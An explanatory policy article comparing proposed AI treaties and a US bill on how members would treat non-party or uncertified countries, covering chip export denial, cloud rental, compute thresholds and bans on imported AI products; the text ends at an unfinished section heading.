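# How proposed AI treaties would treat countries that stay out: chip export denial and import bans

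## What is an obligation toward non-parties, and why would an AI treaty contain one?

An obligation toward non-parties is a treaty rule on how members must deal with countries that have not joined. Several proposed treaties on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, contain such rules. Members would refuse to sell AI chips (processors built for training or running AI models) to outsiders, or would block AI products from countries whose oversight falls short of an agreed standard. As of December 2026 no such treaty is in force, and the proposals come from researchers and campaigners, not governments.

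A country might decline to join the treaty and then order 20,000 AI chips from a company in a member state. The order would cost around $625 million, based on the price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, given in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The member's government would have to decide whether to allow the export. Under the paper's draft treaty, it would apply a presumption of denial, which means it would refuse unless there were a special reason to agree.

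### Why the duty falls on members

An AI treaty cannot simply forbid a non-party to buy chips. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main agreement on how treaties work, calls a state that is not a party to a given treaty a "third State". Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for such a state "without its consent" (United Nations, 1980). Article 35 adds that an obligation arises only if the parties intend it and the third State expressly accepts it in writing.

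So the drafts put the duty on the exporting member. That member breaks the treaty if it lets the shipment go, but the country in the example breaks no treaty by ordering the chips, buying them from another non-party, or learning to make them itself. Some of the drafts' language sounds as if it binds every country. The opening article of Scher and colleagues' text gives only parties the right to own or operate AI chips that, if nobody supervised them, could lead to superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). For a country that has not consented, this provision has legal effect only through what members do.

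Article 34 does not release members from older promises either. A member that has already agreed to trade with the outsider on equal terms, for instance under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, must still do so after it signs an AI treaty, unless the older rules contain an exception.

### The main proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit large training runs and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, outline a "Compute Pause Button" that would use export controls, production caps and licensing to stop training above a set size. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an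 IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose participants would withhold the most advanced chips from states that fail to meet an international agency's safeguards. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, with trade restrictions on those it does not certify. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty requiring audits of models above a threshold of computing power and discuss trade restrictions as one way to attract signatories.

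The proposals also differ over who the outsiders would be. MIRI's draft and the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend both need the United States and China to join, so the outsiders would be countries with much less capacity to build frontier models. The Secure Chips proposal treats a group of US allies without China as the more likely outcome, which would make China, the world's second AI power, the most important outsider.

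### Three kinds of clause

The simplest obligation toward non-parties is to deny them hardware. Members refuse to sell or transfer AI chips to outsiders, and usually also the machines for making, testing and packaging chips, since a country that can buy the machines can eventually make its own chips. Even this clause is less common than the attention it gets might suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found export controls on AI chips in three of them and on chipmaking equipment in two. Their sample omits the Secure Chips Agreement and the certification scheme, and half of it is work on verification methods rather than complete agreements.

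A country that cannot import 20,000 chips may still be able to get the same capability over the internet, by renting chips in a member's data centre or paying to use a model that someone else trained. Clauses on remote access and models would block both. Of the eight proposals, only MIRI's draft addresses cloud access for non-parties, and it makes a ban optional. Its basic version lets non-parties rent chips in member states under the same monitoring that applies to everyone else.

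Access to AI models is harder to restrict by country than chip exports, because a user account is harder to tie to a country than a shipment with a delivery address. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an example from 2026, which involved a national export control rather than a treaty. A US government letter required Anthropic, an American AI company, to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, particularly foreigners working legally inside the United States, so it switched the affected models off for everybody. International access to the more widely used model resumed on 1 July, with tighter guardrails. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer can no longer withhold it from any country.

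Under an import ban, members refuse AI products or services from certain countries, but the ban does not restrict what members sell. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, the ban would cover goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, so a product could be banned merely for containing that AI.

### Non-parties and uncertified states

A non-party is a state that has not accepted the treaty. An uncertified state is one that an international body has not certified as meeting agreed standards for AI oversight. The two groups overlap, but a state can belong to one and not the other.

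Civil aviation, one of the models for the certification scheme, illustrates the difference. The International Civil Aviation Organization has more than 190 member states and audits how well each of them supervises its airlines. If the US aviation regulator concludes that a country's supervision falls below the organization's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States, even if the country is a member. A similar AI regime could shut out a state that had joined in good faith but lacked a competent regulator. It could start without a treaty, because each participating state could write the restriction into its own trade law.

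Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes it unlikely to sign a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could follow their agreement without signing, much as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan treats itself as bound by that treaty's principles and admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the inspecting agency. A similar arrangement for AI would have to say explicitly that Taiwan is treated as a party, because a ban on selling chipmaking equipment to non-parties would, as written, cut off the factories that other countries depend on.

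### Why chips are the usual target

Very few companies can make a leading AI chip. According to Scher and colleagues, the American firm Nvidia designs the vast majority of them and leaves the manufacturing to others. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the rest of the supply chain as of 2026. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor to memory. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. A handful of governments could therefore implement most of a hardware clause. The main limit on this is China's own growing supply chain.

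Training needs chips in bulk because a training run takes a fixed number of floating-point operations (FLOP), and each chip can do only so many per second. MIRI's draft sets a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed would need about two years to do that much work, while 20,000 would need about 14 hours if coordinating them caused no slowdown. Other proposals set the ceiling much higher. Two of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set it at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which would take the same 20,000 chips roughly 19 months.

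The order of 20,000 chips is small by industry standards. There are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, 1.12 million of them attributed to China, so the order is about one in a thousand. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes frontier data centres on the scale of a gigawatt, which is enough to power a million H100s at about one kilowatt each. The buyer in the example would be far from the present frontier, but it could train a larger model than a strict treaty allows its members to train. The lower the members set their ceiling, the fewer chips an outsider needs to overtake them.

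### Three purposes that can pull apart

That possibility leads to the first reason for these clauses, containment, which means keeping dangerous capability from countries that have not accepted the limits. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a US–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Finke considers a treaty signed by the NATO states and China, and imagines that a non-signatory, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a run at the treaty's limit, which would put it roughly level with the leading signatories. Finke treats this as the representative case in which a signatory would want to withdraw, so a failure of containment could also bring down the treaty.

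Another purpose is to stop lax producers from undercutting careful ones. Audits, delays and limits on training cost money, so a country that imposes none of them can be a cheaper place for developers to work. The Secure Chips proposal calls such a country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. The objection is that the haven free-rides on safety that others pay for. This objection would apply even if the haven's models were not especially dangerous.

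The clauses may also encourage countries to join, since those that stay out could lose access to advanced chips or to the largest markets for AI products. Trager and colleagues base much of their scheme on this incentive. The threat of losing access to participants' AI markets is meant to bring states in and keep them compliant. The incentive works only if the exclusion ends when a country complies, and the Secure Chips proposal provides for members to reassess a state that comes into compliance.

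The three aims can conflict once a government has to choose the terms. Suppose the member refuses to ship the 20,000 chips but lets the country rent the same number in a data centre on the member's own soil. This helps with containment, because inspectors can monitor how the chips are used and the operator can cut the power, but it gives the outsider much of what it wanted without joining. If the member forbids the rental too, membership becomes more valuable, but the outsider has more reason to buy smuggled chips or to pay for a chip industry at home, where no inspector would see anything. Neither choice protects the member's firms from a competitor that trains a modest, poorly tested model within the permitted size and sells it cheaply abroad.

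An import ban would deal with that competitor by taking away its foreign customers. It would do very little about a government that wants a dangerous model only for its own use, and Trager and colleagues confine their scheme to civilian AI in any case.

Containment and inducement can conflict even over countries that join. In MIRI's draft, chip sales between parties carry a presumption of approval, but each sale of chipmaking equipment needs the consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues explain that a country might otherwise join, build up its factories and then withdraw. The precaution is sensible if the aim is containment, but it makes membership worth less to a country that hoped to gain a chip industry by joining.

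## What would members have to withhold from countries outside the agreement?

Most of the proposals would deny a country the hardware for frontier AI unless it accepts some form of oversight. They differ a good deal over which goods to withhold and which countries count as outsiders. The table compares three proposals from the previous section with two other texts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is a US bill, not a treaty, but it would set similar export terms.

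| Text | Countries refused | What members would withhold | How firm the refusal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Non-parties | AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Presumption of denial; other advanced chips need authorisation |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | States that fail an agency's safeguards | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips | Refusal until the state complies |
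| Trager and colleagues | Uncertified states | AI inputs, models and products | Optional for each exporting state |
| Miotti | None in particular | AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban on transfer to anyone |
| U.S. Senate | Countries without comparable laws | Computing hardware for large-scale AI | Ban |

### AI chips and chipmaking equipment

MIRI's draft has the most detailed export rules. Every sale or transfer of AI chips, even between two companies in the same country, would need authorisation from the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical staff. Members would give the body at least 14 days' notice, and inspectors could watch the delivery. The body would normally approve sales to buyers in party states and refuse sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to buyers in non-party states.

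The draft gives no grounds for making an exception for the order of 20,000 chips. The technical body would have to authorise any exception, and either the United States or China could block it alone, because each member of the Executive Council can veto the body's decisions. The rule also covers transfers without a sale, so an American cloud company that wanted to install its own chips in its own data centre in a non-party country would face the same presumption as a foreign buyer.

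Scher and colleagues want the Executive Council's consensus for equipment sales even between members, because a factory can keep producing chips for many years. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires a risk assessment for equipment sales but no consensus. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Washington or Beijing could stop any other member from buying a lithography machine if the council had only two members, but neither could do so alone on a council of 15 that decides by majority. Both versions would apply the presumption of denial to non-parties.

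Scher and colleagues mention a harsher fallback in which members would stop making AI chips altogether if they could not keep chips from leaking out. This would leave smugglers with no new supply, but it would also deprive members of chips for uses that the agreement allows.

Article I of MIRI's draft reserves the riskiest chips, and the factories that make them, for parties to the treaty. This could stop new deliveries to other countries, but it would not remove hardware they bought before the treaty. Haydn Belfield, who proposed the Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile chips, because technical progress soon makes each generation uncompetitive.

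Belfield's argument assumes that members keep making better chips, so it is weaker under a treaty meant to halt progress. The If Anyone Builds It treaty would restrict research on designing faster AI chips, so a non-member's old H100s could stay close to the best available until they wore out.

A country could also join, buy hardware and then leave. Article XV of MIRI's draft would require it to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines under supervision. This requirement goes further than export denial, since the departing country would lose hardware it already owned. It also depends on the cooperation of a government that has just decided to leave.

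Article XII allows members to impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military force if there is credible evidence of a superintelligence project anywhere, including in a country outside the agreement. Using force against another country's data centres differs in kind from refusing to sell it chips, which only withholds the seller's own goods.

### Ordinary chips

MIRI's draft also covers chips not designed for AI. Under Article VI(5), a member would need authorisation to sell a non-party any other "advanced" chip, or the equipment to make one, and the technical body would track the sale. These sales would not face a presumption of denial, so they could continue. But Article II defines an advanced chip as one made on a 28-nanometre process or finer. Manufacturers still use that process, which is about fifteen years old, for cars, routers and household electronics. Phones and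 laptops contain much finer chips.

The draft is unclear on whether the rule would cover chips inside finished products. If it did, the technical body would have to authorise and track a non-party's imports of most modern electronics. Even if it did not, a non-party that assembles phones or cars would need permission to import the chips for them.

The restrictions are broad because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, no sharp line separates AI chips from other chips. Their definition of AI chips leaves room for hardware that people can repurpose for AI. A large stock of gaming cards could do some of the same work. A rule that covered only products sold as AI chips would give manufacturers a reason to relabel them.

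Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would have a much narrower list, covering only state-of-the-art AI chips and the very advanced equipment needed to make them. Belfield and colleagues estimated that such chips make up less than 1% of those made on processes finer than 7 nanometres, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A list this short would not affect ordinary trade, which should make it easier for exporting countries to accept. But members would have to keep revising it, because a chip just below the cutoff may be nearly as useful as one just above it, and a buyer can make up the difference by ordering more.

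### Signing the treaty or meeting its standards

Under MIRI's draft, an exporter would have to check whether the buyer's country has joined. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would also require an International AI Agency to find that the country complies with its safeguards. This requirement is modelled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows members to supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Belfield's version would assess the country as a whole, including how its government regulates frontier AI and tracks its chips.

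The difference matters most when a country signs and then breaks the rules. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, it would lose the right to import large quantities of advanced chips once the agency stopped finding it compliant. Under MIRI's draft, it would remain a party and chip sales to it would still carry a presumption of approval, but the Executive Council could find a violation and impose penalties, such as making the country give up hardware. MIRI's draft therefore leaves more room for bargaining and delay. The Secure Chips Agreement depends heavily on the agency's judgement, and a government that lost its chip supply would have strong reason to dispute the finding.

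Belfield's condition could even ease restrictions on China. When Belfield wrote in 2024, US-led controls aimed to cut China off from advanced chips whatever rules it adopted at home. The Secure Chips Agreement would let China regain access if it gave assurances that others could verify.

Trager and colleagues also link exports to an international finding, but more loosely. Exporting states could choose to require certification before they sell AI inputs, models or products to a country. A footnote adds that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient, because current export controls on the AI supply chain seem to depend on other factors too. A country might therefore set up a regulator and pass the audit, and the United States could still refuse to sell it chips. This lets exporting governments keep restricting sales to rivals, but it makes certification less valuable than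 a finding of compliance under Belfield's scheme, which would permit the country to buy.

One exporter's refusal to sell does little if another takes the order. Existing export-control groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, try to prevent this with a "no undercut" policy, under which members do not make a sale that another member has refused. Trager and colleagues suggest the same policy for AI. They also suggest that certification could require states to write the trade restrictions into their own law. A state that kept selling chips to uncertified countries would then risk losing its own supply.

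Under Miotti's treaty, each party would prohibit the transfer of AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to any recipient and report where its own large concentrations of advanced hardware are. The treaty has no rule on chip exports, so it has no test for outsiders. It would not stop a party from selling 20,000 chips to a non-party, which could then use them to train at home a model that the party may not send it.

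Miotti's treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so it might at first have only two members, with nearly every country outside it. The treaty would not require members to restrict chip exports to nonmembers, though each could choose to do so under its own laws. A cap without export terms would therefore contain dangerous systems only if almost every country able to use the chips joined.

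### A US bill of the same design

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026 and announced it jointly with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and the local effects of data centres. Under Section 4, the Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, starting the day the bill became law. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a statement from Sanders's office, presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race.

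The bill defines the goods by their use. It covers semiconductors and any product that contains integrated circuits, including computers, networking equipment and storage systems, but only if they are for an AI data centre or for training or running AI models at scale. In a country that doesn't qualify, a school could still import American laptops, but a cloud company could not import servers for AI. The ban also covers re-exports, so a dealer in a qualifying country could not pass the servers on. Defining the goods by use avoids having to decide which chips are AI chips, but customs officers can examine a chip much more easily than they can establish what the buyer will do with it.

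Chipmaking equipment probably falls outside the ban. A lithography machine contains integrated circuits, but its purpose is to make chips, not to train or run models. A country that lost access to American servers could still buy American tools to make its own chips, unless another export control prevented it.

To qualify under the bill, a country would need laws on much more than safety. These include government approval of AI products before release, measures against job losses, and wider sharing of the wealth that AI companies generate. Data centres would have to create union jobs and receive no government subsidies. They could not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, and local communities could reject them. A country with strict controls on frontier models could therefore fail because it subsidises data centres. That may suit the sponsors' wider aims, but it weakens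 the connection between the export ban and the danger of an unsupervised AI project.

The bill sets no procedure for a country to show that it qualifies, and it gives no role to an international agency. The Commerce Department would presumably decide. Few countries, if any, would qualify on the first day, since even the United States would not yet have the laws the bill describes. With construction frozen at home and most exports banned, American chip companies would have few customers for new AI hardware.

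The bill is unlikely to pass soon. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026) announced a House version on 24 June. The trade publication Broadband Breakfast, in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, reported that it had nine Democratic co-sponsors and little chance of passing in the current Congress. Both versions lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first.

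### Renting chips and using models from abroad

Export rules control where chips go, but not necessarily who uses them. Under MIRI's draft, the buyer in the earlier example could still rent 20,000 monitored chips in a member state.

The renter would face the same limits as a local company. It could run existing models. It could also train a new model with up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without anyone's approval, though 20,000 H100s would reach that limit in less than nine minutes. For a larger run, up to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the host country would have to report the training code and give inspectors access to the data. US and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the draft forbids training unless the technical body has made an exception.

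Renting on these terms would be nearly as good as owning the chips for a company that wants to offer a translation service or a chatbot. A government that wants independence would like it much less, because the technical body would share information about the government's declared training runs with both the United States and China, and the host country could cut off the government's access during a dispute.

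The draft's optional ban on such rentals would make sense if members doubted that they could tell forbidden training from permitted use by monitoring. It would also stop non-parties from doing the smaller training runs that members allow themselves. But members would lose the rental income, and cloud companies would have to find out who their customers really were.

Scher and colleagues also mention blocking non-parties from using AI models over the internet. Under MIRI's plan, this would do less for safety than a ban on renting chips, because the models would be ones that people in member states may use, and some would be open-weight, which a ban could not block. The ban would mostly put pressure on the outsider's government by taking useful services away from its businesses and citizens. One plausible safety gain is that researchers in a non-party could not use members' models to help write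 code for a forbidden training run.

If members keep building stronger models, as they could under the Secure Chips Agreement and the certification scheme, access to a member's newest model could give an outsider capabilities that it could not produce itself. Trager and colleagues include models among the exports that states could make conditional on certification.

They also propose licences for data-centre operators, who could not provide computing power to unlicensed AI firms or for unlicensed projects. An advantage of this rule is that it applies whatever the customer's nationality. However, their example threshold would leave a gap, because operators would need a licence only if they had more than 1,000 data-centre chips. An operator with just under 1,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 12 days. In another of their examples, a model trained with that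 much computing power would itself need a licence, but a developer in an uncertified country might have no regulator at home to require one.

Belfield would have cloud companies tell their government about large computing jobs for foreign customers. This would warn members about a job but would not by itself stop it. The Senate bill restricts only hardware, so a company in a country without comparable laws could still rent American chips, although the moratorium would limit how many were available.

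### How many chips are too many?

Belfield's proposal restricts "large quantities" of chips but does not give a number. Some simple arithmetic shows what the number would depend on. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 calculates in FP8, a fast eight-bit number format, and runs at 50% of its theoretical speed. One chip then performs about 8.55 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, so:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (8.55 × 10<sup>19</sup> × number of days)

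MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored. A 16-chip cluster would need two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days would need about 11,700 chips. The table gives other combinations, using MIRI's 2025 chip price.

| Size of training run | Chips for a one-year run | Chips for a 100-day run | Price of chips for the 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
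| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 32 | 117 | $3.7 million |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 320 | 1,170 | $37 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 3,200 | 11,700 | $370 million |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 32,000 | 117,000 | $3.7 billion |

The limit on chip sales to non-parties depends mainly on the size of training run that members want to prevent. If the ceiling is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, as in MIRI's draft, a non-party could reach it within a year with 32 chips, which cost about $1 million. Almost any allowance large enough to be useful would be too large, so refusing sales by default makes sense. If members are worried only about runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or more, they could let each non-party have around 1,000 H100s, since a run of that size would then take more than three years.

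The Senate bill measures size by electrical power. It counts a site as an AI data centre if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has very dense server racks or liquid cooling. It also counts smaller sites if they develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. At about one kilowatt per chip, 20 megawatts would supply 20,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under two months. The power limit alone would therefore let through projects that treaty members might want to stop.

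Members would have to limit the total number of chips a country received over several years, because under a limit on each order, a buyer could place ten orders of 1,200 chips and have enough for the 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They would also need to count in H100-equivalents, since newer chips are more powerful, and to allow for smuggled chips and chips the country made itself. Belfield thinks a registry of advanced chips could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

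The limit would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 11,700 chips to train today would take about 3,900 after one year and about 430 after three. MIRI's draft would restrict the research behind this trend, but researchers in countries outside the agreement could continue it. In urgent cases, the draft lets the head of the technical body immediately change the training ceilings and the size of monitored clusters for 30 days, or longer if the Executive Council approves.

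MIRI describes its assumptions about speed as optimistic. In a 16-bit format, an H100 works half as fast, so the run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need about 23,400 chips. A poorly organised project would need even more. A government setting a limit should probably still use the lower figures, because it most needs to stop outsiders that use their chips well.

A harder problem is that countries also need chips to run models, and a limit on numbers treats a hospital's server the same as part of a training cluster. Belfield describes one possible solution, which is to build chips that exchange data with each other only slowly. Such chips would be hard to combine into a large training cluster but could still run models in small groups, so members could sell them to countries that they would refuse ordinary AI chips. The technology is not ready, however. In 2025 Scher and colleagues expected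 it to take another two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand secret tampering by a capable state.

The limit also affects whether members would notice a country that evaded it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. A non-party that gathered 11,700 chips in one place would run a serious risk of discovery, while one that gathered 117 might well escape notice. With a ceiling as low as MIRI's, members would therefore have to stop the chips before they left the seller.

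## How would a ban on AI products from uncertified countries work?

An import ban limits where a country can sell its AI products, while denying it chip exports limits what it can build. Of the main proposals, only the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues relies on an import ban. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies on export denial, and the treaty Scholefield and colleagues recommend includes no import ban. MIRI's researchers support import bans in a blog post, but the articles on training and chip sales in their draft treaty do not contain one.

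### From an international standard to a national ban

Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, an International AI Organization would first work with national regulators to set minimum standards for AI companies, data centres and the governments that oversee them. In their example, before training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a company would tell its national regulator which data, training methods and hardware it planned to use. The regulator would need the technical means to check that the company used that hardware.

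The organization would then assess whether each country had written the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. It would not monitor companies unless a government asked it to, as a small country might to avoid paying for a specialist agency. Even then, the government would have to punish violations itself.

The certifying organization could not stop shipments itself, so each participating country would need its own law against imports from uncertified states. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic form of enforcement in which countries choose whether to impose such restrictions. Because each legislature would draft its own ban, a product might be legal in one member state and illegal in another.

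Suppose a company in an uncertified state sells software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays. A hospital in a member state could not buy it, however carefully the company had tested it. Passing its own audit would not help the company, because the organization certifies countries, not firms. The company would have to wait for its government to set up a competent regulator.

This is hard on careful companies, but testing alone cannot yet establish that a finished model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues point out that changing the prompts in a test can significantly change the results, and they cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which does not think such tests can certify a system as safe. A regulator that has seen the training plans, the data and the company's security has evidence that a border inspector could not get from the product.

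### What the ban would cover

Trager and colleagues describe the scope of the ban in several ways, which would affect very different amounts of trade. Their abstract refers to "goods whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified jurisdictions. Their section on enforcement refers to "relevant AI products" and would require every jurisdiction in the supply chain to be certified. Their later list of steps for states would require "any AI involved in product development" to have been trained in a certified jurisdiction.

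A ban on AI products would cover things people buy for the AI itself, such as X-ray software or a chatbot subscription. These are fairly easy to recognise. The supply-chain condition would also stop a company in a certified state from selling X-ray software built on an uncertified state's model.

A ban on goods that embody AI would also cover machines with a model inside. If a tractor factory in a certified country bought its self-steering software from an uncertified country, other members would have to refuse the tractors. Makers of cars, cameras and household appliances would have to find out where their software suppliers got the models.

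A ban on goods developed with AI would go much further, because it would also cover products that contain no AI. Suppose an engineer used a model trained in an uncertified state to redesign the casing of a water pump so that it needed less metal. The pump would be illegal to import, even if it had no computer in it. Any program written with an uncertified coding assistant would also be illegal to import. A pump from an uncertified state could be legal if its designers had used only models trained in certified states, because this wording depends on where the training took place.

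It is not always clear which country a model was trained in. A company in an uncertified country could rent chips in a certified one. That would arguably be acceptable, because Trager and colleagues' licensing rules would let the data-centre operator serve only licensed developers. But a company might also do the main training in one country and the final training in another, and Trager and colleagues do not specify which would count as the place of training.

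Any of these bans would be easier to apply if it covered only large models. Trager and colleagues focus on frontier AI and use 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training compute in their licensing example, so members could adopt that figure as a minimum. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. The number has grown since, but a regulator could still list these models and record where each was trained. The minimum would also exempt spam filters and many of the small models built into machines.

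### MIRI's argument for banning AI services

In a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes banning imports of AI services developed in countries outside the treaty, mainly because less careful companies there could undercut companies in member countries. The team expects the companies that lose business to lobby their governments against joining. It worries that this reluctance could spread, because even responsible companies in undecided countries would fear competing with less careful ones.

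This ban would depend on membership, not certification, so a member with a weak regulator would keep its access to other members' markets. The companies MIRI is worried about could move to that country unless the treaty's own inspections stopped them.

The post cites Article XII of the draft treaty as the basis for trade restrictions in general. But that article targets superintelligence projects, so it would be a poor basis for a permanent ban on cheap, fairly harmless chatbots. Such a ban would probably need a separate article.

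It is also unclear how much business the ban would affect. The team argue elsewhere in the post that countries without many AI chips could not run high-end models at a competitive cost. If so, the services that could undercut members' companies would come mostly from non-parties that already had large stocks of chips, and the ban would matter most in the treaty's early years, before those chips wore out.

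### Proving where the AI came from

A customs officer inspecting water pumps cannot tell which AI model, if any, was used to design them. The law would have to make the manufacturer responsible for providing this information. The manufacturer could declare the models its engineers had used and give the licence number of each, and the officer could then check the numbers with the regulators that issued them.

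The manufacturer could not prove that its staff and suppliers had used only approved AI. An engineer who pasted a drawing into an unapproved chatbot at home would leave no record at the company. To sign the declaration with confidence, the manufacturer would need to monitor its staff and persuade every supplier to do the same. Careful companies would spend the most on this, and those that skipped it would seldom be caught unless an employee reported them.

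A model inside a machine is easier to identify, because investigators may be able to extract its parameters and compare them with those of published models. Light fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) usually changes the parameters only slightly, so a close match is good evidence of origin. But investigators cannot make this comparison if the model runs on a distant server that receives a tractor's camera images and sends back steering instructions. The manufacturer could then replace the model after the tractor had passed customs.

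Software that arrives over the internet does not pass through customs, so a government would have to order app stores, payment companies and cloud providers to stop dealing with the banned product. Such orders could work reasonably well against a company that wants paying customers, because it needs someone to process payments, but they would do little about a free download. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export control frameworks would have to change, but do not describe how.

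### A foreign open-weight model, fine-tuned at home

A harder case involves a company in a member state that makes insurance software. Suppose a lab in an uncertified state publishes an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about as much as Scher and colleagues report for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The company downloads the model and fine-tunes it on old claims, using just under 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in about a week. It then sells the resulting program to insurers at home and in another member state.

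Whether a ban would cover the program depends on how the law is written. Trager and colleagues refer to "import or sale" and require the whole supply chain to be certified, so a law that followed their wording would block the program's sale even in its home country. A law that mentioned only imports might not cover those sales at all, because nobody sold the original model to the company and the finished program is a domestic product.

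A ban on goods that embody AI would clearly apply to the program's content, since most of it came from the foreign lab. However, the abstract refers only to imports, so an insurer at home could buy the program but an insurer in the other member state could not. The ban would then restrict trade between two certified countries without keeping the foreign model out of either, because companies in both could download it.

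A ban on goods developed with AI would cover both the program and a common workaround called distillation, in which the company could use the foreign model to write thousands of example answers and train its own model on them. The new model would contain none of the foreign parameters, so it would probably escape a ban on goods that embody AI. Foreign AI would still have helped develop it, though a regulator would find this very hard to prove.

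MIRI's ban on services would probably allow the program, because a company in a member state developed and runs it.

| What the ban covers | X-ray software from an uncertified state | Tractor with an uncertified model inside | Pump designed with an uncertified model | Insurance program fine-tuned in a member state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products | Illegal | Probably legal | Legal | Illegal if the law covers sales and the original model |
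| Goods that embody AI | Illegal | Illegal | Legal | Illegal to import; legal at home unless the law covers sales |
| Goods developed with AI | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal to import; legal at home unless the law covers sales |
| AI services from non-parties | Illegal if sold as a service from a non-party | Legal | Legal | Probably legal |

Members could decide that enough fine-tuning turns a foreign model into a domestic one. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI suggest that a company that modifies a model should take on a model provider's duties if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If members borrowed that threshold, it would be about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in this example, more than 130 times what the insurance company used, so the program would still count as foreign.

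Scher and colleagues think nobody can feasibly stop people from using open-weight models released before their treaty takes effect, but that members could prevent large modifications to them. Their draft limits further training of an existing model to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The insurance company would stay well below that limit and would not need approval.

### The US rule on connected vehicles

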